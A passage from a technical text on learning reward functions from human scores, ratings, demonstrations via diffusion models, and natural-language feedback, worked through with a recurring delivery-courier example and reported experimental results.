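$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu'}\big[(v_*(S) - v_{\hat\pi}(S))^2\big] \le \frac{2\,(C_{\pi_*} + C_{\hat\pi})}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{(the first bound)}$$

$C_\pi$ is the largest factor by which the policy π visits any state more often than ν does. It is at least 1, so at γ = 0.9 the multiplier is at least 400. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that the $C$ terms are very hard to estimate, so a designer can't use the bound to decide how many runs to collect. But the bound does show that the runs should cover the states a good policy would visit.

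### Features that always move together

If two features always change in fixed proportion to each other, $\lambda_m$ is zero and the bounds no longer apply. Suppose the user scores only routes on which minutes and metres add up to 10: 10 minutes and 0 metres, 8 and 2, 6 and 4. The true weights give scores of 8.0, 7.4 and 6.8, but $c$ = 8, $a$ = 0, $b$ = 0.3 and $c$ = 20, $a$ = 1.2, $b$ = 1.5 give the same scores. The courier takes D under the first alternative and E under the second. More scores on such routes would not show which weights are correct.

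This happened with an automated phone line for booking a technician. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, applied an earlier version of the method to 740 calls, which callers had rated from −1 to 1. Each feature was a transition between two stages of the call. One stage always led back to the same other stage, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of the transition into it from the effect of the transition out. The researchers added a penalty on large weights, which always produces a single answer. But the penalty divides the credit based on the size of the weights, not on evidence about what callers wanted, and that division could be wrong in a redesigned system where the two transitions no longer occur together.

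On 200 calls not used in the fitting, the predicted returns differed from the ratings by 0.29 on average. Some of the worst errors came from a missing feature. Callers who accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned gave low ratings, but the system recorded a booking and the call counted as a success under the inferred reward.

### Random environments and a booking system

El Asri and colleagues first tested SBIRL on 50 randomly generated environments, each with 100 states and 5 actions per state. Each state had its own feature, so $d$ was 100. A random policy produced runs of about 100 steps. Each run's score was its true return (between 0 and 10) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, rounded to a whole number. As the number of runs rose from 100 to 1,000, the loss from following the inferred reward fell towards zero. With 500 runs, the loss grew steadily as the noise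 increased.

They then tested how good demonstrations have to be for ordinary IRL to match SBIRL without scores. The demonstrator acted optimally in some states and at random in the others. They gave SBIRL the runs with scores, and gave two ordinary IRL methods the same runs without scores. These methods were Projection, from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, and SCIRL, which treats the problem as classification. The table gives the share of states in which the demonstrator had to act optimally for each method to match SBIRL.

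| Runs | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 60% | about 40% |
| 500 | about 80% | about 55% |

More data helped SBIRL more than it helped the other methods, which can't learn much from additional bad examples. But the test favours SBIRL, because the simulated scores follow its assumptions almost exactly and the comparison leaves out the effort of rating 500 runs.

The other test used a spoken system for making appointments. In *DINASTI*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2014) had collected 1,734 French dialogues between 385 testers and a system that chose its actions at random. The testers rated each dialogue from 1 to 10. For SBIRL, El Asri and colleagues trained a model to predict these ratings from the number of turns, the speech recogniser's rejections and average confidence, and task completion. They then simulated new dialogues, scored them with the model, inferred a reward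 and trained a policy on it. They compared this policy with a baseline written by hand.

| Policy | Predicted satisfaction | Turns | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.266 | 6.5 | 0.878 |
| SBIRL, 500 dialogues | 8.373 | 5.6 | 0.796 |
| SBIRL, 1,000 dialogues | 8.424 | 4.9 | 0.791 |
| SBIRL, 1,500 dialogues | 8.446 | 4.8 | 0.790 |

Task completion here is the user's preference for the chosen slot plus half the system's preference for it. The learned policies therefore finish sooner but with slightly worse appointments. El Asri and colleagues consider this a better compromise because long dialogues are known to annoy users. But the dialogues were simulated, and the same model of user ratings supplied both the training scores and the evaluation. The experiment shows that SBIRL can raise a rating model's output, by 0.18 points out of ten, but provides no evidence that a caller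 would prefer the new policy. If the model gives too little weight to a convenient appointment, the policy will make the same mistake.

### From numbers to classes

Regression takes the distance between a 6 and an 8 literally, though few raters could say what two points are worth. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask only for a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", and apply it to video clips of one or two seconds. The reward is a neural network. The program computes the predicted return of every rated clip and rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then places boundaries $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_K = 1$ between the $K$ classes so that each interval holds as many clips as the person put in that class. For a clip with rescaled return $R$, the model's probability of class $i$ is

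$$Q_i = \frac{\exp\big(-k(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-k(R - B_j)(R - B_{j+1})\big)}$$

where $k$ sets how sharply the classes divide. Training minimises $-\sum \log Q_c$ over all the clips, with $c$ the class the person chose for each.

White and colleagues compared the method with learning from pairwise comparisons. In simulation, it did better than the comparison method on a walking task when it used five or six classes, but on a four-legged robot it did better with two or three classes and got worse with more. They also had 20 people spend 30 minutes rating clips in two classes and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. Participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, but because each comparison involves two clips, they got through more clips per minute when comparing. They found rating less demanding, and the policies learned from ratings were similar or better.

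The method is sensitive to its settings. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raised the return on a simulated cheetah from 130 to almost 300, using two rating classes, by changing the network's activation function. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, argue that the loss ignores the order of the classes, so confusing a 3 with a 4 is penalised as much as confusing it with a 1. This criticism is only partly right, because the formula for $Q_i$ already makes a class less probable the further away the return lies. Still, they got better results on six simulated tasks by adding a second loss term for predicting a number derived from the rating. Both groups used synthetic ratings.

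A more basic problem is that the loss pulls the returns of all the clips in a class towards the same value. Suppose the careful user calls routes A and B good and C bad. The loss is lowest when A and B have the same return, which requires $b$ = 1.5$a$. The rounded scores gave the same ratio, so the courier again takes E.

### Learning only the order

El Asri and colleagues had already suggested in 2012 that preserving the order of the rated runs might matter more than matching their numbers. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, built a method on this idea, Ranked Return Regression, or R4. At each training step, it draws one run from each class, ranks the runs by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the classes:

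$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

Here $c(\tau_i)$ is the class of the run, counted from 0 for the worst, and $\hat R(\tau_i)$ is its rank, also counted from 0. If the user puts C, B and A in classes 0, 1 and 2, but the current reward is the hurried user's, the ranks are reversed and the loss is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. True ranks don't change when the weights change slightly, so the loss would have no slope for the program to follow. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which are close to whole numbers but change smoothly.

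Kharyal and colleagues proved that a reward minimises this loss exactly when it gives every run in a higher class a higher return than every run in a lower one. The proof assumes error-free ratings, a reward model flexible enough to represent the true reward, and exact ranks. A second theorem allows small errors in the soft ranks, up to 0.39 with five classes. They also showed that White and colleagues' loss can exclude the true reward, as it did for the courier.

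The guarantee doesn't narrow the choice to one reward. With A and B good and C bad, any positive weights with $b > 0.83a$ fit perfectly. The solutions now include the careful user's ratio of 2.5, but also a ratio of 1.5. The courier should take D only if the ratio is above 2, so R4 doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion about D, but only because it leaves the question open. The policy will still depend on which solution the training reaches.

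Kharyal and colleagues show that when ratings are noisy, the loss steers each run's rank towards its average rating. Random mistakes are therefore tolerable as long as better runs get higher ratings on average. If a rater consistently rates the worse of two runs higher, the method will still learn the wrong order.

In simulated tests on six control tasks, R4 learned faster than White and colleagues' method and three comparison methods on three tasks, and reached higher final returns on four. Eight people then rated clips of two simulated robots, and R4 trained on 100 ratings from each person. On Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, the average return was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the older method. On Hopper, the averages were 1,410 and 724. Participants chose their own number of rating classes, from 4 to 12, and some classes contained a single clip, so R4 evidently copes with untidy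 data. However, the returns are calculated from the simulator's built-in reward, and participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. A policy that suited participants better could therefore have had a lower return.

### Scores, comparisons or demonstrations

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from numerical answers, in seven online experiments with 100 participants each. Scores are therefore not always more informative, even though two scores can be converted into a comparison and a comparison can't be converted into scores. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for derived ones. For people's ages, they were 13% and 17%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, the opposite of what White and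 colleagues found. The results probably differ because estimating a distance is harder than saying which of two is longer, whereas calling one short clip good or bad is easier than watching two and choosing.

Shah and colleagues also proved that, under standard models, the error depends on the number of items and answers in the same way for both kinds of evidence, so which kind is better depends on how noisy each answer is. They advise trying both on a few cases with known answers, measuring the noise, and choosing accordingly.

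Regardless of noise, comparisons can't reveal that every option is bad, so scores or classes are better for a system that is still performing poorly, or when someone has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Comparisons are better for separating the best candidates, which tend to get similar scores near the top of a scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combined the two in simulation, using low-effort ratings to find the promising items and then comparisons mostly among those. When errors about the top items counted most, mixing raised the correlation with the true values from around 0.6 to over 0.9. Devoting anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget to comparisons worked about equally well. However, the budget was equivalent to 100,000 ratings for 100 items, far more than most projects could collect. Mixing had no advantage when all items counted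 equally and both kinds of question took the same effort.

Demonstrations make sense when competent people do the task anyway. In El Asri and colleagues' simulations, 300 unscored runs were enough for ordinary IRL to match SBIRL if the demonstrator got roughly half the states right. Scores are worth collecting when the available runs are worse than that or nobody can perform the task. A designer who has both demonstrations and scores can use the scores to rank the demonstrations, which is one of the methods for imperfect demonstrators.

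When two routes are close, which routes the user is asked about can matter more than whether they compare or score them. At temperature 1, the careful user prefers D to E in only 57% of direct comparisons, so it takes about 120 comparisons to have a 95% chance that the majority favours D. Scoring D and E takes about 130 ratings in total, if the user's scores vary by a point. Scoring the old routes and working out the answer from the weights takes almost 1,200 ratings.

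## Recovering a reward with diffusion models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn the gradient of the log density of their training examples, which statisticians call the score. Roboticists also train them on demonstrations to generate movements. If the demonstrator is noisily rational, the learned gradients contain information about what the demonstrator wants. A program might therefore recover a reward from them without the unstable adversarial training of policy and discriminator used in GAIL and AIRL.

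### Learning a slope by removing noise

Slopes need actions that vary continuously, so the choice between routes A, B and C won't do. Suppose instead that the courier is passing a flower bed, and its user steers it at some distance $a$ from the edge. Over many deliveries, these distances follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 0.4 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1. The density gradient is then

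$$\frac{d}{da} \log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{a - 0.4}{0.1^2}$$

At 0.6 metres, the gradient is −20. The minus sign means that the user's more usual choices lie closer to the bed.

A learner has only the recorded actions, so it estimates the gradient in three steps.

1. Take a recorded action and add random noise, $\tilde a = a + \sigma\varepsilon$, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise.
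2. Give a neural network the noisy action, the state and σ, and have it predict ε.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error, and repeat.

The network learns to predict ε by ordinary regression, without an adversary. It can't recover ε exactly, because many pairs of action and noise produce the same $\tilde a$. The best prediction is the average ε for that noisy action, and dividing this average by −σ gives the gradient of the log density of noisy actions. With σ = 0.05, the average ε at 0.6 metres is 0.8, so the gradient is −0.8/0.05 = −16.

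The result is −16 instead of −20 because the noise widens the distribution. With σ = 0.1, it would be −10. Less noise gives a more accurate slope, but the training data then includes hardly any examples far from the recorded actions. Diffusion models therefore train on many noise levels at once.

### Comparing where the learner and the demonstrator go

In *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this kind of training to replace the discriminator. Their algorithm, SMILING, needs only the states the demonstrator visited, not the actions. It trains one denoising network on those states and then repeats two steps.

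1. Train a second denoising network on the states that the learner's earlier policies visited.
2. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning. The cost of a state is the first network's error in predicting the noise minus the second network's error.

A state that is typical of the demonstrator but not of the learner has a low cost because the first network denoises it better. The subtraction is necessary because even a perfect network makes some error, which would otherwise distort the cost. In effect, the policy reduces the squared difference between the density gradients of the two state distributions, averaged over noise levels.

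Wu and colleagues tested SMILING on six simulated control tasks, with five expert runs of 1,000 steps for each task. It did better than every baseline on five of the six tasks. On a running task, an adversarial method called DAC learned faster at first but became unstable and finished behind SMILING. On humanoid walking, SMILING came close to the expert's performance with 5,000 expert states, while DAC needed 25,000.

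One possible reason is that a density gradient can be a simpler function than a good discriminator. For the courier's distances, the gradient is a straight line, while the best discriminator between two normal distributions is a curve. When Wu and colleagues restricted both methods to linear functions on the running task, DAC got much worse, but SMILING still learned well.

SMILING still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, and its objective is formally a two-player game, although the second player only solves a regression. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the two networks give the same output and the cost is zero everywhere. SMILING is therefore a good way to imitate, but its final cost can't serve as a goal for training another policy.

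### From the slope to the value

Slopes of the demonstrator's *policy* are more useful for this purpose. In a task with many steps, a noisily rational demonstrator chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/T\big)}{Z(s)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of an action, often called the soft Q-function, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a)/T - \log Z(s)$. Since $Z(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, it disappears from the gradient:

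$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{T} \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

The density gradient is thus the slope of the value divided by the temperature. For the courier at temperature 1, the value falls at a rate of 20 per metre at $a$ = 0.6. Adding up the slopes gives

$$Q(s,a) = -50(a - 0.4)^2 + c(s)$$

so steering at 0.6 metres is worth 2.0 less than steering at 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the difference would be 1.0. The term $c(s)$ is unknown and can differ from state to state. The way someone steers past a flower bed doesn't show how much they like being there in the first place.

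Ji and colleagues proved that if every estimated slope is within η of the true slope, the estimated difference in value between two actions is off by at most η times the distance between them. An error of 2 in the courier's slopes would change the difference of 2.0 by at most 0.4.

The identity also assumes that a person with no preferences would choose every distance equally often. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* relaxes this assumption with a reference policy, which describes behaviour without any reward. It subtracts the reference policy's density gradient from that of the demonstrations. Suppose the courier's steering, left alone, would produce distances with a mean of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2. The slope of the value at 0.6 metres is then −17.5, and the user's preferred distance is 0.37 metres instead of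 0.4. Demonstrations alone can't identify the reference policy, so the designer has to supply it.

### Gaps and loops

A program can add up slopes only where it knows them. Suppose the flower bed stands in the middle of the path, and the user passes it on the left nine times out of ten, with equal precision on both sides. At temperature 1, the reward for passing on the left must be about 2.2 higher, the natural logarithm of 9. But if the two groups of actions are far apart, the slopes within each group are almost the same as if the user had chosen each side equally often. The program would need the slopes in the gap between the groups to find the difference of 2.2, and there are no recordings there. Adding a lot of noise fills the gap but distorts the slopes.

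In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in rewards for humanoid robots and train their reward on relative values as well as slopes. The gap also limits a result of Ji and colleagues. They proved that the recovered value ranks all the actions in a state correctly, but the proof requires correct slopes everywhere, including where the demonstrator never goes.

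When an action consists of two or more numbers, the learned slopes can also contradict each other. A denoising network usually outputs an arrow for each action, and these arrows may not be the slopes of any single reward function. Suppose a network outputs the arrow (−$y$, $x$) at every point ($x$, $y$). Adding up the changes in reward that these arrows imply along the sides of the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), going anticlockwise, gives 2. No reward function can have these slopes, because the starting action would have to be worth 2 more than itself.

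The remedy is a network that outputs a single number, the energy, which the program differentiates to get the arrow. Low energy means high probability, so the value is minus the temperature times the energy, plus $c(s)$. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) notes that training with this constraint takes more computation, and describes the inconsistency in an unconstrained network as small but not zero. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, found that the inconsistency can hurt performance, but also that the constraint can limit what a network can model. According to *Give Me a Brake!* (2026), other researchers have found that constrained networks do as well as unconstrained ones with comparable architectures, and that exact sampling doesn't require the constraint. The constraint is therefore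 optional for generating movements, but a reward needs one consistent number for each action.

### One network for the policy and the reward

Ji and colleagues built EnergyFlow on such an energy network. It generates an action by starting from noise and following the slope of the energy, which also supplies a reward. On five simulated manipulation tasks, EnergyFlow succeeded 93.8% of the time on average, compared with 91.2% for Diffusion Policy, which used the same main network but output arrows directly. The largest gain was on a tool-hanging task, where EnergyFlow succeeded 84.2% of the time and Diffusion Policy 77.2%. EnergyFlow also performed better when the researchers moved objects further from their demonstrated positions. The constraint didn't reduce performance, at least in these tests.

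Using the energy as a reward for a new policy was harder. Ji and colleagues trained new policies on two of the tasks, and those trained on the raw energy stopped improving early. The raw energy includes the unknown $c(s)$, so a policy can get more reward by staying in familiar states than by making progress. Ji and colleagues therefore subtracted the average energy of random actions in the same state. Policies trained on this "centred" reward succeeded almost as often as those trained on a detailed hand-designed reward. Policies did best when a reward for completing the task was added to the centred reward.

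Centring removes $c(s)$ but introduces another term that depends on the state. If the random actions come from a standard normal distribution, the centred reward for steering at the ideal 0.4 metres is 58 where the user's distances have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 14.5 where the standard deviation is 0.2. A policy could therefore get more reward by staying longer where the demonstrator was precise, which may be why adding the task reward helped.

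According to the paper's abstract, the reward outperforms those from adversarial methods. But the reward experiment compared it only with the raw energy, the task reward and the hand-designed reward, and the imitation experiments did not include GAIL or AIRL.

### Separating the reward from the value

Even a perfectly recovered $Q$ mixes the goal with the dynamics. A high value for turning left might mean that the user likes the street on the left, or only that it leads quickly to the customer. Rearranging the equation for $Q$ from maximum causal entropy isolates the reward, by subtracting the value of what comes next:

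$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning (LFIRL) carries out this subtraction in three stages, each of which runs only once.

1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, and fit a network for $Q$ to its slopes. Then estimate $V$ from $Q$ by regression.
2. Estimate the missing $c(s)$ for each state. LFIRL chooses values that keep the implied rewards small and make $Q$ zero once the task is over.
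3. Compute the reward from the formula above and train a network to predict it.

The preference for small rewards in the second stage is an assumption, since the demonstrations contain no direct evidence about $c(s)$. In theory, an error in $c(s)$ doesn't change the best policy in the original environment. If the estimate is too high by some amount, the formula adds that amount to the reward in one state and subtracts its discounted value from the reward for the step into that state, and these changes cancel along a run. In practice, results got worse when the researchers left this stage out.

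The first stage also has a term that pushes the value of each recorded action a fixed margin above the values of slightly altered copies. This conflicts with the noisily rational model. If the user once steered at 0.6 metres, the term favours 0.6 over 0.5, although steering at 0.5 is really worth 1.5 more. The results depend heavily on the margin. In a small maze, policies trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but only 57% and 61% of the time with margins of 0.5 and 2.

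Across six tasks, LFIRL's rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.66 for AIRL and 0.69 for the best alternative. The table shows the results for three mazes, with 2,000 demonstrations each.

| Maze | Correlation with true reward | Success of a new policy | Training time, LFIRL | Training time, fastest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.83 | 98% | 0.43 hours | 1.38 hours |
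| Medium | 0.76 | 39% | 1.07 hours | 2.65 hours |
| Large | 0.84 | 31% | 1.80 hours | 3.05 hours |

The saving in time is clear, but the large maze has both the highest correlation and the lowest success rate. Like some of GRACE's programs, the reward there may be accurate but guide a policy too little along a long route.

The noise level also matters, as the courier's slopes suggest. Increasing it eightfold cut success in the small maze from 98% to 68%. In separate tests on simulated bodies, the effect of the reference policy varied by task. Replacing a uniform policy with a Gaussian one lowered the return on Swimmer from 285 to 208 but raised it on Hopper from 3,414 to 3,868.

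### When to choose this route

Diffusion-based methods suit tasks with continuous movements, such as walking or handling objects, when there are plenty of varied recordings. They are particularly useful when several policies will share one reward, because a reward from a pretrained diffusion model can stay fixed. By contrast, *FMP* (2026) explains that the discriminator in Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a popular way to teach simulated characters to move, needs retraining for every new policy.

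A fixed reward also helps when the learner starts far from the demonstrated behaviour. A discriminator then rejects everything the learner does, so it gives almost no guidance, while a denoising network trained with enough noise still indicates a direction towards the demonstrations. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoids this way, starting with a high-noise version of the energy and switching to lower-noise, more precise ones as the policy improved. Its results were comparable to AMP's, so the main benefit was more stable training.

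LFIRL has an advantage when running trial policies is expensive or dangerous, because it works entirely from recordings, although these must include runs of the reference policy as well as demonstrations. SMILING needs many trial runs, so it makes more sense when there is a good simulator and a few expert runs whose actions weren't recorded.

Adversarial training remains the more natural choice for discrete actions, where slopes are undefined, and for demonstrators who hardly vary their actions. For example, if the user's distances had a standard deviation of 0.01 metres, the slope at 0.6 metres would be −2,000, and adding noise with the same standard deviation would halve it.

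## Reading a goal from instructions, descriptions and feedback

When someone says "keep off the flowers", the courier learns directly what it might otherwise need many deliveries to work out. To treat the sentence as evidence, a learner needs a model of how people with different rewards would talk. The probability that someone with a given reward would say these words is the **likelihood** of that reward. The learner uses it to update the posterior, just as it does after observing a choice of route.

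### Actions, features and judgements

An utterance can convey an action to take, a feature that matters, or a judgement of what the learner has just done. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) takes this division from research on how human teachers give feedback. The learner derives a likelihood differently from each form. Suppose the courier initially considers the user equally likely to be careful or hurried.

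"Take A" is a choice between routes, so it has the same effect as a single delivery by route A. The two users would choose A with probabilities of 0.554 and 0.088, so the instruction raises the probability of "careful" to 0.86.

"Keep off the flowers" names a feature. Suppose that speakers name a feature in proportion to its weight. The careful user then mentions flowers with probability 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.714, and the hurried user with probability 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.167. If the user says this after "Take A", the probability of "careful" becomes

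$$\frac{0.554 \times 0.714}{0.554 \times 0.714 + 0.088 \times 0.167} = 0.96$$

A judgement such as "good job" only makes sense together with the behaviour it refers to. In the system that Sumers and colleagues built, a program turns the tone of a remark into a number ζ and treats it as a noisy measurement of reward, much as score-based IRL treats a rating:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(w \cdot f,\ \sigma^2)$$

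Here $w$ holds the reward weights and $f$ the features the remark is about. Suppose the courier took route A, and the program scores a contented "fine" as −2, with σ = 2. Route A is worth −2.0 to the careful user and −5.0 to the hurried one, so the careful user is exp(9/8) = 3.1 times as likely to make the remark, and even odds become a 75% probability that the user is careful. The hard part is finding $f$. Unlike "yellow is bad", which concerns one feature, "good job" concerns everything about the last run, so praise for route A doesn't show whether the user liked the clean wheels or the leisurely pace.

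The figure of 0.96 is based on counting the two remarks as separate pieces of evidence. The figure is too high if the user mentioned the flowers only to explain the choice of route A, because even a hurried user who chose A just this once would almost certainly have given the same reason.

### Why this and not something else

Taken literally, "keep off the flowers" doesn't distinguish the two users, because both would rather not cross a flower bed. A listener who considered only whether the sentence was true would stay at 0.86. A listener reaches 0.96 by also asking why the user mentioned flowers and not time. This is **pragmatic inference**, which interprets an utterance by considering what else the speaker could have said.

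The usual formal version, from cognitive science, is the Rational Speech Acts framework. It has three parts, where $u$ is the utterance and $w$ is whatever the listener wants to know, such as the weights:

$$P_{\text{literal}}(w \mid u) \propto \mathcal{L}(u, w)$$
$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(u, w)\big)$$
$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(w \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid w)\, P(w)$$

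The literal listener rules out only what contradicts the words' dictionary meaning, $\mathcal{L}$. The speaker is noisily rational and tends to choose words with a higher usefulness, $U$, to that literal listener. The pragmatic listener then infers why the speaker chose those words. The standard example is "I ate some of the cookies". This is literally true of someone who ate them all, but that person would normally have said "all", so the listener concludes that some are left.

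The conclusion is only as reliable as the model of the speaker. The table shows the probability of "careful" after the user has said "Take A" and "keep off the flowers", under different assumptions about how the user chooses what to mention. The last row uses invented probabilities for users who leave out what they consider obvious.

| How the user picks what to mention | Careful user mentions flowers | Hurried user mentions flowers | Probability of "careful" |
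|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the weights | 0.714 | 0.167 | 0.96 |
| Noisily rationally, with the weights as rewards and a temperature of 1 | 0.574 | 0.401 | 0.90 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Leaving out what seems obvious | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.76 |

In the last case, the remark is evidence *against* a careful user, but a courier that assumed proportional mentions would still arrive at 0.96.

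A listener could protect itself by learning how each speaker talks. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. The models built block structures from the instructions of two speakers, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. With one speaker, the natural guess (for example, that a new stack has the same colour as the last one) was always right. With the other, it was wrong for 8 of the 12 vague instructions. GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reported less confidence in their work for the unreliable speaker. When the models were allowed to ask for the missing detail, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and each question deducted 5. Guessing lost 3.3 points on average with the unreliable speaker, while asking gained 5, so the best strategy was to question only that speaker. Instead,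 the models tended either to question both speakers or to guess despite their lower confidence. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the result shows that a system can recognise an unreliable speaker without acting accordingly.

### Learning from chat messages

Sumers and colleagues studied what people say when nobody restricts their language. They paired 208 people for a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send chat messages. Judgements appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in only 6%. Teachers mostly described the valuable shapes at first and switched to praise as the learner improved.

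The researchers then built three artificial learners.

- The **literal** learner splits messages into phrases, classifies each as a judgement, instruction or description, and applies the regression above.
- The **pragmatic** learner adds two rules. A phrase with no detectable tone, such as "pink circles", counts as praise. Features that the teacher doesn't mention lose value after every message.
- The **neural** learner has no such rules. It is a small network that learned to predict the teacher's weights from the messages and moves in the first experiment.

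Another 148 people each taught one of these learners live. The results are percentages of the most points available.

| Learner | Live teaching | Replayed messages from the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human learners, even though the humans saw their points after each round. Its rules helped most with descriptions. Given only descriptions from many different teachers, the pragmatic learner earned 58.2% of the available points and the literal learner earned 40.6%. The neural learner did much better with many teachers than with one, which suggests that individual habits of speech hurt its performance. It also misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

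The second pragmatic rule suits this game, where a teacher has little reason to mention worthless shapes and the researchers could tune the rule's strength. It would be risky for the courier, because whenever the user said "keep off the flowers", the rule would also change the estimated weight on minutes, even though the user had said nothing about time.

### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

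Whether silence means indifference depends partly on what the speaker is trying to achieve. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, model a speaker who wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible over the next $H$ decisions. The speaker can see the first decision but not the later ones, so the value of an utterance is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\, U_{\text{future}}$$

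They call $H$ the horizon. Instructions are best when it is short and descriptions when it is long.

The courier example shows why. Suppose a third user has $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.3, so that routes A, B and C have rewards of −3.0, −2.7 and −3.3. The instruction "Take B" gets the best route today but doesn't help in the new neighbourhood, where a literal listener would choose between D (−3.6) and E (−2.7) at random, for an average of −3.15. The description "Be quick" gets C, the worst route, today but E later. With one later delivery, the instruction is slightly better, with a total of −5.85 against −6.0. With two, the description is better, with a total of −8.7 against −9.0.

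To test whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants advise tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Each participant saw the tourist's first patch of mushrooms and knew whether the tourist would later visit zero, one or three unknown patches. They chose one utterance from menus, either an instruction to pick a particular mushroom or a description such as "spotted is worth +1". Participants mostly gave instructions when there were no later patches and descriptions when there were, and 96 of the 99 used both.

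The researchers then gave the 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners. A pragmatic listener that is given the horizon can give less weight to an instruction meant only for the first patch. One that isn't given the horizon can infer it from the form of the utterance, since an instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present. Over new patches, where a perfect choice would earn 1.75 on average, the literal listener earned 0.79. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, the one given the true horizon earned 0.93, and the one that inferred it earned 0.94.

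Surprisingly, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly, so a listener with some doubt about the speaker made fewer mistakes. Participants also exaggerated less than the theory predicts. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward would call a +1 feature +2 to make sure the listener notices it, but participants often preferred the accurate description. Their choices from menus were easier to model than ordinary speech, because the listener knew every alternative the speaker had.

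### One sentence, two kinds of evidence

People often mix the two forms. "The route without flowers" picks out route A as clearly as "Take A" does, and also gives a reason. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model such sentences with a speaker who is partly trying to get the right action now and partly describing the reward:

$$P(u \mid r) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid r) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid r)$$

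Here α measures how much the speaker cares about the present choice. Suppose users always refer to route A as "the route without flowers". With α = 0.5, the careful user says this with probability (0.554 + 0.714)/2 = 0.634 and the hurried user with probability (0.088 + 0.167)/2 = 0.128. Starting from even odds, the probability that the user is careful rises to 0.83. Multiplying the two kinds of evidence would give 0.96 again, but it would treat one sentence as two independent pieces of evidence.

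Lin and colleagues tested the model on a flight-booking game. One player had secret weights on eight features, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops, and described the best of three flights to a partner. In later rounds, with new flights, the partner could guess without help or ask for another description. The players earned more if the partner guessed correctly, so the first player had a reason to say things that would also be useful in later rounds. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

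Their learner estimated the weights from the utterances in 91 of these games. They then checked how often the estimated weights identified the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the learner uses | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the user meant | 52.8% |
| Only the description of the reward | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
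| Perfect knowledge of two random features | 51.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of three random features | 60.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the words, and adding the choice of flight gave only 1.3 points more. Early in a game, the words contributed more because people tend to begin with their strongest preferences. By the fifth or sixth utterance, people were often repeating themselves, but each new choice of flight still revealed something about all eight features. The advantage of using both over words alone was statistically significant only at this stage.

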